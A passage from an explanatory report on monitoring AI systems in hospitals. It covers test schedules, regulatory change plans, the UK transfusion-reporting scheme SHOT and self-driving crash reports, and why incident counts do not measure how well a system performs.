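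A hospital could likewise retest an AI system after every known change and use scheduled tests to catch the rest. To choose a schedule, let *λ* be the number of unannounced faults per month, *C* the monthly cost of a fault until someone finds it, and *c* the cost of a test. If the hospital tests every *T* months and each test finds every fault, a fault lasts *T*/2 months on average. The monthly cost is therefore

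*c*/*T* + *λCT*/2

which is lowest when

*T* = √(2*c*/(*λC*))

Suppose a test takes 30 hours, a fault appears every ten months, and each fault takes up 60 hours of staff time a month. The best interval between tests is then about three months. If faults were four times as common, it would be half as long.

After a model update, testing the new version on the same notes as the old one can give stronger evidence of a change than testing it on the same number of new notes. Suppose the old version made errors in 15 of 300 notes and the new one makes errors in 24. If the versions were equally good and had read different notes, a gap this large would occur about 14% of the time. If they read the same notes, the hospital can focus on those where the results differ. Say the new version fixed three errors and introduced 12. If the versions were equally good, a split this uneven would occur only about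 4% of the time.

Old notes can't reveal a change in the inputs, so the hospital also needs a recent sample. Neither set shows whether doctors still check the drafts. If doctors are making fewer edits, the drafts may have improved or the doctors may have stopped reading them. Someone would have to review some signed summaries to find out which.

When a control sample fails, Milkins and colleagues require the laboratory to investigate every result since the last successful control and to resolve the problem before accepting new results. A ward that produces 20 summaries a day and tests every three months could have about 1,800 to review after a failure. Testing the system on the same few notes every week would reduce that to about 140 for any fault those notes can detect.

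The hospital would also want to return to the last version that passed. The vendor may have withdrawn that version, so the hospital should settle this in the contract.

### Updates that regulators approve in advance

Since December 2022, US law has allowed FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" for a medical device. In a plan for an AI-enabled device, the manufacturer describes the updates it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application, provided it follows the plan. FDA's guidance on these plans, finalised in December 2024, covers both updates that differ between sites and updates that are the same everywhere.

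This makes it easier to fix a device quickly, but a hospital may use a version that nobody has tested there. The manufacturer's tests may be good evidence about the average hospital but still miss a local problem. A hospital should therefore ask for notice of each update, even one that FDA has approved in advance.

After release, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving AI-enabled devices to FDA, as they must for other devices. These reports can reveal a dangerous fault, but they don't regularly measure accuracy. In September 2025, FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use and detect when it drifts.

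The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. A change doesn't require a new assessment if the provider specified it in advance and the original assessment covered it.

### Thirty years of transfusion reports

In a 1991 survey, 245 haematology departments reported 111 cases of patients receiving the wrong blood, with six deaths. The UK's haemovigilance scheme, SHOT, followed in 1996. It began as voluntary, and only 94 of 424 hospital sites sent reports in the first year. By 2025, according to Poles in *Participation in United Kingdom (UK) Haemovigilance*, every NHS organisation was reporting except one that used very little blood.

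Hospitals report reactions and errors, including near misses that never reached a patient. Near misses made up about a third of the 4,046 reports that SHOT analysed for 2025. For serious cases, SHOT also grades how likely the transfusion is to have caused the outcome. It withdraws about 17% of submitted reports, for example because an event turned out to be unrelated to the transfusion.

Some of these reports led to major changes. Early reports linked transfusion-related lung injury to plasma from female donors, so the blood services began using male donors for fresh frozen plasma in 2003. Suspected cases fell from 36 in 2003, with seven deaths, to 11 in 2012, with none. SHOT also received reports of 24 bacterial infections between 1996 and 2002, six of them fatal. The blood services began diverting the first 20 ml of each donation, which may contain skin bacteria, and later screened platelets.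 Bolton-Maggs and Cohen found no reported cases after 2010.

SHOT has had less success with human error. A group of professional bodies aimed to halve laboratory errors by September 2012 and failed. In 2025, errors still accounted for 83% of reports. SHOT published safety standards that July, but *Key Messages and Progress Update* (Narayan, 2026) lists SHOT's lack of regulatory authority as one of the standards' weaknesses.

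The clearest successes were changes that a few blood services could make for everyone, whereas preventing errors depends on staff in hundreds of hospitals. When AI incidents are reported, providers might likewise fix shared faults much faster than hospitals change how their staff use the systems.

### Incident reports for self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have one of the more developed AI reporting schemes. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, a September 2026 paper by Lin, Guo and colleagues, examines the crash reports that the US road safety agency NHTSA requires. NHTSA's current reporting order took effect in June 2025.

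| | SHOT | NHTSA crash reports |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Mainly hospitals | Vehicle manufacturers and operators |
| What they report | Reactions, errors and near misses | Crashes that meet set criteria |
| Quality of reports | SHOT reviews them and withdraws those that don't qualify | Some are incomplete or unverified, and several may describe one crash |
| Measure of use | Blood components issued | None |
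| Legal force | SHOT has no regulatory authority, but UK law requires reports of serious reactions to a regulator | Mandatory |

California has also collected reports of disengagements, in which a test car's automated driving stops and a person takes over. These are a little like near misses. The state has since adopted broader reporting rules, so earlier and later years are harder to compare.

Neither scheme would cover the hospital's discharge-summary system. FDA's reporting rules would apply only if the software counted as a medical device.

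### Why incident counts don't measure performance

Lin and colleagues argue that people often compare systems using operational records that were designed for monitoring. The more miles a company's cars drive, the more opportunities they have to crash. Companies also choose different roads and differ in how much they learn about each crash. A low crash count could therefore result from a safe system, an easy route or poor records.

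The same problem would arise if two hospitals compared their incident reports:

reports = uses × error rate × share of errors reported

Here are two invented hospitals with the same kind of AI system:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries produced | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Incident reports | 20 | 10 |
| Reports per 1,000 summaries | 1 | 2 |
| Share of errors reported | 10% | 50% |
| Actual errors per 1,000 summaries | 10 | 4 |

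Hospital A looks worse on the number of reports and better on reports per summary, but its actual error rate is two and a half times as high as the other hospital's. In practice, neither hospital would know what share of its errors staff report. Bolton-Maggs and Cohen found that UK hospitals submitted from zero to 6.8 reports per 1,000 blood components, with large differences even between hospitals that used similar amounts of blood.

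The measured risk also depends on which deaths are counted. Narayan and colleagues put the risk of death related to transfusion at about 1 in 40,000 components for 2025, and the 2012 figure was 1 in 322,580. The 2025 figure includes deaths that were only possibly related to transfusion and 15 deaths linked to delays, so transfusion almost certainly didn't become eight times as dangerous. Only one death, or about 1 in 2.2 million components, was definitely due to a transfusion. Some of the rise may still be real, since SHOT points to growing pressure on hospitals.

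Better records can make a comparison fairer. Waymo's mileage data allowed Kusano and colleagues to compare crashes over 7.14 million miles in the company's driverless cars with estimates for human drivers, but Waymo had an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues recommend that such studies disclose their methods and data access, and that outsiders repeat them where possible.

Even that mileage is far too low to compare rates of fatal crashes reliably. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its cars were probably no worse.

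Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", in which evaluators first state what they want to claim, then specify the outcome, amount of use and conditions the claim covers. They should also document how the data were collected and who had access. It is best to do this before deployment, because missing information may be impossible to recover later.

The UK supplemented SHOT's incident reports with national audits, which check what hospitals do whether or not anything has gone wrong. The first, in 2003, found that 86% of patients wore an identification wristband during transfusion, and by 2011 the figure was 99.5%. A hospital could audit its AI system in the same way by having a doctor check a random sample of summaries each month.
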